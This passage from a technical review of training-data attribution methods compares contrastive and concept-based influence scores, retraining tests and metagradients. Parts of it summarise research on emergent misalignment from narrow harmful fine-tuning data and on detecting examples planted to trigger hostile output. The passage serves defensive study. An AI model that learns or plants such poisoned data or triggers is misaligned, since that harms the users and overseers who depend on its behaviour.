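Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether influence scores reflect more than surface similarity. They scored 5 million documents for their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The models had 7 and 35 billion weights. If a document teaches a procedure, it should have a similar influence on every question that uses the procedure. For the 7-billion-weight model, the document scores for different questions about the slope of a line through two points had an average correlation of 0.32.

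To check whether the similar wording explained this, the researchers added control questions such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" These resemble the real questions but need no calculation, and their correlation with the real ones averaged only 0.05. However, the answers to the controls had a different format. The model answered a real slope question in numbered steps and the control in a few plain sentences, so this difference could partly explain the drop from 0.32 to 0.05.

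Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that formatting explains some of the correlation. For linear equations, they attribute the correlations mainly to superficial features. The highest correlation between two factual questions was 0.63, between one about the chemical symbol for gold and one about the name for a housefly larva. The questions are on unrelated subjects, but both begin with "what" and both answers end with a short term in quotation marks.

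The documents are better evidence that content matters. The top 100 included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. The models' answers were worked solutions in prose, so gradients matched them to documents in other formats, which did not happen in the experiment on fine-tuning formats.

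The studies differ in what they compare. A fine-tuning example's gradient comes only from its answer, which may be one letter. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, a pretraining document's gradient covers 512 tokens, most of which have no particular answer format. Kim and colleagues similarly say that the pretraining studies concern "a different object".

Another difference is that both pretraining studies used EK-FAC preconditioning, whereas Kim and colleagues used plain cosines. This could matter a great deal. When Grosse and colleagues ranked passages for the 810-million-weight model by the plain dot product, the top results had no noticeable connection to the query, whereas the EK-FAC results clearly shared words with it. Preconditioning might therefore weaken format matches between fine-tuning examples too. The two sets of findings are compatible, but the abstract matches in pretraining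 data don't show that LESS finds reasoning skills.

### Subtracting the gradient of a wrong answer

All the corrections so far change how a method compares gradients. Another approach changes the query so that it no longer contains the format. The investigator writes a second, nearly identical query with a wrong answer and subtracts its score from the first query's score.

Write $s$ for whatever the two query gradients have in common, so that $g_+ = s + u$ for the right answer and $g_- = s + w$ for the wrong one. For any training gradient $g_z$,

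$$g_+\cdot g_z - g_-\cdot g_z = (s+u)\cdot g_z - (s+w)\cdot g_z = (u-w)\cdot g_z.$$

The common part cancels exactly, however large it is, and we don't need to identify it first. The same is true for an influence function, because the argument still holds with $H^{-1}$ between the gradients.

In the multiple-choice example, the errors were (−0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6) for the answer A and (0.1, −0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6) for B. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which removes the 0.6 that trained the model not to begin a sentence. This works whatever probabilities the model gives, because the errors for two possible next tokens differ only on those two tokens. Both queries use the same prompt, so the activations up to that point are identical and the shared error cancels in every layer's gradient.

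In the final layer, a training question whose answer is C now has an error factor of zero with this query, but one whose answer is A has an error factor of 1. Unrelated questions could therefore still rank highly because their answer is A.

Sindlinger and colleagues apply this subtraction, which they call the influence contrast, to facts and grammar, and test it by retraining models without the relevant sentences. One of their pairs is "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The first three words and their context are the same in both sentences, so their contributions cancel. Only the pronoun and the full stop after it affect the score, so a sentence about boys or injuries gets no credit for predicting the first three words.

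Normalising the query gradients before subtracting them can undo some of this cancellation. Suppose the gradients are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 4), with a common first coordinate. Subtracting them gives (0, 1, −4). If each is first scaled to length 1, the first coordinates become 0.95 and 0.6, and subtraction leaves 0.35 in the first coordinate. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract normalised scores, so the cancellation is exact only when the two query gradients have the same length. Subtracting first and normalising afterwards avoids the problem.

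### Replacing the loss with a concept

Some questions about a model have no single right answer to contrast with a wrong one. Someone may want to know which examples made a model malicious, and any one malicious answer will also contain a subject, a style and a good deal of incidental detail. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the answer with a measure of the trait itself. They start with a vector $v$, a direction in the activations of one layer that corresponds to the trait, and measure how far the activations $a_\ell(x)$ on a text $x$ point along it. The score of a training example is then

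$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta\bigl(v\cdot a_\ell(x)\bigr)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The backward calculation now starts from $v$ instead of from the errors on the answer's tokens, so the form of the answer no longer determines the error signal. Weights in layers after $\ell$ have zero gradient because they can't affect activations at $\ell$. But the text $x$ still supplies the activation factor in every earlier layer, so training examples can still match the query's wording.

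Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, with the harmful halves containing conspiracy theories, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school math problems. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained two models and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. The concept scores worked better for filtering than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring examples also had a strong effect. For insecure code, it raised the evil rating about tenfold, from close to 1 out of 100 with the full dataset.

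In one query, the model had recommended violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers grouped the training examples by topic and compared how much each group influenced the answer. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest. The concept scores, which use the changed target, instead ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality highest.

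A much faster method scores each example without gradients, using $v\cdot a_\ell(z)$, which measures the trait's presence in the example's own activations. For 1,000 examples this took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the concept gradients, not counting the time to estimate $H$. It was also the best method on a collection of real conversations. Training on all of them raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that this method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8.

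On the mathematics mistakes, though, the activation method sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations contain little of the trait, yet training on such sums can still make the model worse. The gradient methods did better because they can detect examples that look irrelevant but still affect the model.

### Separating concepts in generated images

Image generators have a similar problem, as the style matches for the generated picture of Eevee showed. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pencil drawing of the Pokémon character Pikachu, for which ordinary TRAK returned other pencil drawings instead of pictures of Pikachu.

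The generators they study start from random noise and remove it step by step, using a network that predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current image from a text prompt. Concept-TRAK compares the prediction for the full prompt, $c$, with the prediction for the prompt without the concept, $c_-$ ("pencil drawing"). It builds a loss whose gradient is proportional to

$$-\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c_-)\bigr)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c),$$

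where $x_t$ is the noisy image. Whatever the two prompts contribute equally to the prediction cancels in the first bracket. As with a wrong answer, the subtraction removes what the two have in common, but here it takes place in the error signal before the method calculates the gradient.

In one test, the researchers trained a generator on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, then asked it for red triangles. They counted how many of the top ten training images had the right shape or colour. D-TRAK and DAS are two earlier methods for image generators.

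| Method | Right shape | Right colour |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 60% | 30% |
| D-TRAK | 100% | 0% |
| DAS | 100% | 0% |
| Concept-TRAK | 80% | 90% |

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because no training image was both red and a triangle, so the two percentages for a single ranking can't add up to more than 100. Concept-TRAK could exceed that because it produced a separate ranking for each concept. A test on photographs of faces had a similar limit. The training set had no pictures of smiling men with glasses, so no single ranking could average more than 67% over the three features. DAS reached that limit, and Concept-TRAK averaged 97%. For combinations that were in the training data, DAS did slightly better, 96% to 92%. The advantage of a concept query is that it can target one feature of an image at a time.

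In a third test, a generator was taught a new concept from a few pictures, and each method then searched for those pictures among 100,000 others. Across 48 cases, TRAK placed 4% of the pictures in the top ten, and the full Concept-TRAK method placed 95.5%. Adding the new query to TRAK raised the figure only to 26%. The largest gain, from 56% to 95.5%, came from normalising the gradient at each stage of noise removal. All three tests measured whether the retrieved pictures show the right thing, but none involved removing pictures and retraining the generator.

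### What the investigator has to supply

A contrastive query needs a wrong answer, and the choice of wrong answer affects which passages it favours. Comparing "Cadillac was formed in Detroit" with the same sentence ending in "Chicago" favours passages that make "Detroit" more likely, including passages about other Detroit companies. Many outputs, such as a poem or a long explanation, have no obvious near-identical wrong version. Someone also has to write a suitable pair for each query, whereas normalising and preconditioning apply to any query automatically.

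Concept targets need a vector or a prompt that isolates the trait, so the investigator must already suspect a particular trait. If a model gave a strange answer for an unknown reason, searching with a vector for "evil" would return training examples related to evil, whether or not they caused that answer.

Kowal and colleagues tried one way around this with a small story-writing model that they had trained to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after that training and used the new ones as concepts, without using any knowledge of the trigger. Ranking examples by their influence on these features separated the planted examples from the ordinary ones with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The method requires a copy of the model from before it learned the behaviour and data that contains the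 behaviour.

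## Whether irrelevant-looking examples did influence the model

Researchers know which examples caused a behaviour they planted in a model, but nobody knows which examples caused an ordinary answer, so people tend to judge a ranking by reading the examples in it. The podcast notice mentions neither Cadillac nor Detroit, so someone judging this way would conclude that it can't have taught the model where Cadillac was formed and that its high score must be wrong.

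The unstated premise of this argument is that a reader can see a connection between an answer and any text that influenced it. The wrong solutions to school mathematics problems that Kowal and colleagues studied are a counterexample, since training on them can make a model give malicious answers about other subjects. But that dataset was chosen for its bad effects, and ordinary training text could be different. The counterexample also doesn't show that the podcast notice influenced the answer, because a text retrieved by mistake would also have no visible connection to the query.

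Two studies from late 2026 tested the premise on ordinary text. Both relied mainly on grammar, where a program can check whether a sentence contains a given construction.

### Finding the sentences that taught a rule

Sindlinger and colleagues set up a test in which they knew which training sentences mattered. They picked a property that a program can detect, such as a reflexive pronoun ("himself" or "themselves"). They trained one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. Both models scored pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers kept only the pairs for which the full model preferred the correct sentence and the other model did not. The removed sentences seem to have made the difference for those pairs, so an attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

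They did this for four points of grammar: reflexives, quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), wh-islands and negative polarity items. The wh-island rule keeps a question word next to its noun ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"). Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The largest models used the GPT-2 design with 356 million weights and were trained on 5.6 billion tokens of text.

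For each pair, the methods ranked 5 million training sentences by influence contrast, which is the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the wrong one. All the methods compressed and normalised the gradients. They differed only in preconditioning, which the gradient cosine did not use. The last three columns give the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without the property | Pairs kept | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
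|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four. The gradient cosine was the weakest method overall, although TrackStar did much worse than it on wh-islands.

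Many of the successes were matches on a single word. At the largest size, between 79% and 99% of the sentences that K-FAC correctly found contained the same item as the query, so a query with "himself" mostly retrieved other sentences with "himself". The word-matching formula BM25 found reflexives every time.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested K-FAC under many definitions of whether a pair depended on the relevant sentences. K-FAC nearly always found more of these sentences for pairs that depended on them than for pairs that didn't, though the gap was small for reflexives and wh-islands. If the methods were only matching words, they would find the sentences equally often for both kinds of pair.

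The wh-island figures also depend on an unreliable filter. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences the filter picked out had the structure, and it missed 38% of the sentences that had it. Some of the top-ten examples counted as misses may therefore contain the structure.

For facts, the property was whether a sentence contained both names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The two corpora were Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and the English Wikipedia. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three differently worded sentences. Sentences with both names made up at most 35% of the top ten on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best here, with K-FAC close behind.

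Even these figures are probably too high for a search of a full corpus. The methods ranked every sentence that contained both names, but only a sample of 5 million of the others. In the full Wikipedia corpus, the relevant sentences would be ranked against almost 40 times as many others.

For reflexives and negative polarity items, ranking by the correct sentence alone found far fewer relevant sentences than ranking by the contrast between the correct and wrong sentences. For facts, wh-islands and quantifiers after "there", the two rankings were similar. Someone who has only a model's answer, with no wrong version to subtract, could therefore get a much less relevant list for some questions than for others.

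### What the other results contained

Up to half of K-FAC's top ten sentences for negative polarity items and wh-islands, and about 70% for reflexives, lacked the property the query tested. Sindlinger and colleagues examined these sentences and found that most still had part of what the query needed. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. The rule for negative polarity items involves both a negative and a word like "anymore", and a sentence with only one of them could still help. A reader who didn't know which rule the query tested would probably call such sentences irrelevant.

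For facts, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model contained only one of the fact's two names, and 19% contained both. A sentence that mentions Paris but not France can't state that Paris is the capital of France, but training on it can make the model more likely to output "Paris" in general, which also raises the probability of the right answer.

The design of the experiment gives another reason to take these sentences seriously. To filter the corpus, the researchers removed sentences with both names, and also sentences with one name unless that name appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. They included the one-name sentences because earlier work had found that removing just the sentences with both names only partly suppresses a fact. But they counted a result as correct only if it had both names, so some of the sentences they counted as misses were among those whose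 removal made the model forget the fact.

Another 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This group overlaps with the others, since most of the fragments contained a correct name. Sindlinger and colleagues blame normalisation, which favours short texts because a single match makes up more of their gradient. The fragment may have influenced the model a little, so the mistake is that it ranked too high.

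Some of the remaining results used the query's wording about something else. Between 4% and 9% stated the same relation with a different answer, and between 2% and 13% contained the wording, such as "capital of", but neither name. These sentences may have taught the model what kind of word comes next, just as the abstract about Bulgarians could help with a question about Korea.

On Wikipedia, the full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model missed, but the filtered model also got 158 right that the full model missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the facts interfere with each other. For example, with the sentences about Warsaw gone, "Warsaw" is no longer a competing answer to "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. If that is right, sentences about Poland had been affecting an answer about the Czech Republic.

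Chance could also produce such reversals. The two models started from the same weights but saw the training data in different orders, and each was trained only once. If all the reversals on Wikipedia were noise, then about 158 of the 261 facts the researchers kept might be noise too. A method can't find the source of a difference caused by the order of the data.

The pattern across properties fits this explanation. The methods did best on quantifiers after "there", where only one of 70 pairs reversed, and worst on reflexives and facts, where reversals were common. But there are only six cases, counting the two sets of facts, and the properties differ in other ways. Filtering and retraining shows that a method can miss sentences that matter, but not whether the sentences it returned instead had any influence, because nobody removed those.

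### Removing influential sentences that lack the construction

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed irrelevant-looking examples and retrained in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They first trained five models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 points of grammar. For each point, they ranked the training sentences by influence and discarded those that contained the construction. They then removed the top 60,000 of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again.

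Each query was a combination of several hundred sentence pairs. For a pair with a correct sentence $x^+$ and a wrong one $x^-$, write $m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-)$ for the margin by which the model prefers the correct one. The loss for the pair and its gradient are

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \nabla\ell = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m,$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Since $m$ is a difference between two sentences, this is another contrastive query. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 if the model has no preference and about 0.05 if $m$ is 3, so pairs that the model finds difficult count for more. Averaging over hundreds of pairs about different people and objects should also cancel much of their subject matter and leave the grammar. The scores came from EK-FAC, normalised in the same way as the version of RelatIF that limits the change in losses.

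Dai and colleagues compared this with removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, and with removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the queries according to BM25. They trained each new model from the same starting weights and with the same data order as its original, then tested it on pairs not used in the ranking. The table gives the average accuracy over five models for some of the removal rules.

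| Rule | Nothing removed | Random sentences removed | BM25 sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this sketch", not "this sketches" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Regular and irregular plurals with verbs | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| "more than 5" against "at least 5" after a negative | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| "ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
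| Reflexives that agree with a distant subject | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 rules in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

Removing the sentences for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points but on other rules by a median of only 0.3, so the removed sentences were not just good training text in general. They shared little vocabulary with the queries, with BM25 scores only 1.15 to 1.33 times those of random sentences, but were more similar in grammar. The researchers broke each filter into conditions, such as the presence of a relative clause, and counted how many a sentence met. For the 11 rules where this comparison made sense, the removed sentences met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the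 rate of the random ones.

One query pair contrasted the sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" with a wrong version ending in "itself". The training example "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." ranked high for all five models. Someone looking for texts about patients or couches would reject it, but in it "themselves" refers to a plural subject despite the intervening word "ESPN".

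For five of the rules, the construction was common enough to allow one more comparison. Removing 60,000 random sentences that contained the construction lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences that didn't. On the rule about "more than" and "at least", accuracy was 71.3% after removing the random sentences and 40.1% after removing the influential ones. The comparison was uneven, since the influential sentences had the highest scores, the others were chosen at random, and many sentences with the construction stayed in the corpus. Removing some of those sentences is similar to removing the blog post about Cadillac, which makes no difference because thousands of other pages say the same thing.

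So influence doesn't have to be visible, at least for grammar in small models. But not every odd result is necessarily a real influence, because the test removed 60,000 sentences at once, and many of them could have had no effect. For two of the rules, Dai and colleagues also removed only the top 20,000, which produced about 60% of the full drop. The higher-ranked sentences therefore seem to have mattered more, but this result doesn't show whether any particular sentence had an effect.

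The largest drops also call for caution. Accuracy on one rule fell to 6.3%, which means the model preferred the wrong sentence almost every time. Losing its knowledge of the rule would only have reduced it to guessing, which is right half the time. The original models were barely better than chance on that rule, and Dai and colleagues say that removing the sentences may have changed how the model treats the test's sentence templates. The filters could also have let through some sentences that contain the construction. One of their own examples includes "those products", a case of the "this sketch" rule that the filter missed because "products" was not on its word list.

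### What retraining can and cannot certify

Retraining gives the most direct evidence of influence, but it applies to groups of examples. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 hours on a modern graphics processor to get this evidence for 15 rules, with models less than a hundredth the size of the one that produced the podcast notice. Yeh and colleagues also removed examples in groups in their deletion tests with word embeddings.

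Removing a group of pages shows the joint effect of those that state the same fact, but it can hide that one page has no effect when the others have a strong one.

Random variation limits how small an effect retraining can detect. In the second study, removing random sentences moved the average accuracy on one rule from 55.4% to 50.7%, even with the starting weights and data order held fixed. Changes of that size would hide the influence of a single sentence. Detecting the podcast notice's influence would require either very many retrained models or a different kind of test.

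### Further training of the finished model

Many people who want to explain a model have only its final weights. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that they should ask a different question, namely how sensitive the finished model is to an example. To measure this, they continue training from the final weights, once on all the data and once without the example, and compare the query's loss:

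$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[L(q,\theta_{-i}^{\xi}) - L(q,\theta_{\text{all}}^{\xi})\bigr].$$

Here $\theta_{-i}^{\xi}$ is the weights after further training without example $i$, and $\theta_{\text{all}}^{\xi}$ is the weights after further training with all the examples. The average is over $\xi$, the random order of the data. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of example $i$ from the effect of training for longer.

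The gradient dot product is a simple approximation to this. Write $R$ for the total training loss, and suppose that the weights move a short distance $\Delta$ that lowers $R$, with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ for moving too far. To first order, the best movement is $\Delta_{\text{all}} = -\nabla R/\lambda$. Leaving out example $i$ removes its gradient from $\nabla R$, so

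$$\Delta_{-i} - \Delta_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla L(z_i,\theta), \qquad a_i \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z_i,\theta).$$

Including the curvature of the loss gives an influence function with damping.

Wei and colleagues tested these approximations on four tabular datasets, an image classifier and a text classifier. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and averaged over 100 random orders. The dot product initially agreed with further training about as well as any method, but its agreement got worse as training continued. The agreement of influence functions declined less but never reached the dot product's best level. On the image and text data, every method agreed poorly with further training.

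Gradient cosine generally did worse than the dot product, which makes sense because the derivation gives no reason to normalise. Averaging over more random orders improved agreement for all datasets, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 orders.

Further training can show that a finished model still responds to an example, but not that the example shaped the model. Suppose the model learned a fact from one page and now predicts that page almost perfectly. Its error on the page is close to zero, so the page's gradient is tiny, and a little further training without the page will change almost nothing. This test would therefore give the page a low score even though it was essential. The tail-patch score has the same weakness. TrackStar's results scored higher on it than sentences known to state the fact, but this is only indirect support for the idea that texts can influence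 an answer without stating it.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

A metagradient measures an example's effect on the training run that actually happened. Give each training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss, and let $f_q(w)$ be the query's loss at the end of training with those weights. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and removing an example sets its weight to 0. The metagradient is the derivative of $f_q$ with respect to the weights, calculated backwards through every training step. It predicts the effect of removing a set of examples $S$ as

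$$\Delta_q(S) \approx -\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f_q}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}.$$

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, uses this calculation for attribution. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) compared MAGIC's predictions with the results of retraining 300 models on random subsets of the data. For an image classifier, the linear datamodeling score was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the examples and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on 2,048 pieces of children's stories, the score was above 0.99 in both cases.

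These scores are far higher than those of the gradient methods on GPT-2, but the tests were different. Chen and colleagues kept the starting weights, data order and all other randomness fixed when they retrained, and for the language model they measured only the influence of the fine-tuning examples. We can therefore use a metagradient to find out whether an example changed this model's answer, but not whether it would matter in another run. A page might score highly only because it came near the end of training, and with a different order some other page would take its place. The page would have influenced this model, but that would explain little about why models trained on this text give this answer.

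Adding up separate effects also misses interactions, because two pages that state the same fact may each have a derivative close to zero even if removing both would change the model. A single page can also have a derivative close to zero if the model would have learned the fact just as well with the page at half weight. Changing the weight slightly from 1 then makes no difference, but setting it to 0 does. Effects like these may explain why the image classifier scored lower with 5% of the examples removed.

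The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because every query needs its own backward pass through the training run. Chen and colleagues reduce this with SPELL, a method that combines queries. The derivative of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their derivatives, so one pass is enough for any mixture of queries. SPELL chooses a small number of mixtures and uses them to estimate the scores for every query. With 50 passes for 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, it scored 0.34 on the image classifier and 0.39 on the language model. With 100 passes it scored 0.45 and 0.55. That was better than the other low-compute methods they tried, but well below the full calculation.

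The companion method, MAGE, aims to reconstruct the table of influence values itself. For the image classifier, a quarter of the queries accounted for 99.2% of the sum of the table's squared values. MAGE reproduced the values for those queries almost exactly, so its overall error was tiny even though it learned little about the queries with the smallest values. A low overall error could therefore hide poor attribution for the query someone wants to explain.

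Full metagradients would allow a more direct test of irrelevant-looking results. If unrelated-looking texts still ranked at the top under near-exact scores, a crude approximation couldn't explain all of them, but if they disappeared, the approximation would be the likely cause. Chen and colleagues measured how well the scores predict the results of retraining, but didn't examine what the top-ranked examples look like. A high linear datamodeling score doesn't show whether those examples influenced the model, because it comes from removing random sets of examples, and the top ten make up a very small part of such a set.

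### Agreement between methods

A strange result may not be more trustworthy just because several methods return it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) measured how often 12 methods agree on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods compare examples by their gradients, the model's internal activations, vectors from a separate embedding model, or shared words.

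Methods of the same kind tended to represent documents similarly, but methods of different kinds agreed much less. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated. Methods agreed more on which of two examples was more influential, and agreement between methods of the same kind was often above 75%.

For that last measure, Schoenegger and Roth fitted a small model for each query that predicts one method's choices from the other's scores. The fitted model can reverse the order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as predicting each other perfectly. This may explain how the gradient methods and the influence function could predict each other's choices well while their full rankings had negligible correlation on average.

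Comparing methods with each other doesn't measure whether any of them is right, as Schoenegger and Roth say. The gradient methods all start from the same gradients, so a direction common to those gradients could lead them all to the same mistake. Disagreement with a method based on shared words doesn't show that a result is wrong either, because that method would never find an influence that involves no shared words.

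Agreement between different kinds of method can still help explain an odd match. When Schoenegger and Roth read the nearest neighbours of individual examples, they found refusals of unsafe requests grouped with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date, though the two have no subject in common. Gradients, internal activations and the separate embedding model all tended to group them, so the match can't come only from how gradients pass through shared weights. In both cases the assistant states a limit on what it can do or knows, and the answers may also be similar in form. Only retraining the model without the refusals would show whether training on them changes the answers about dates.
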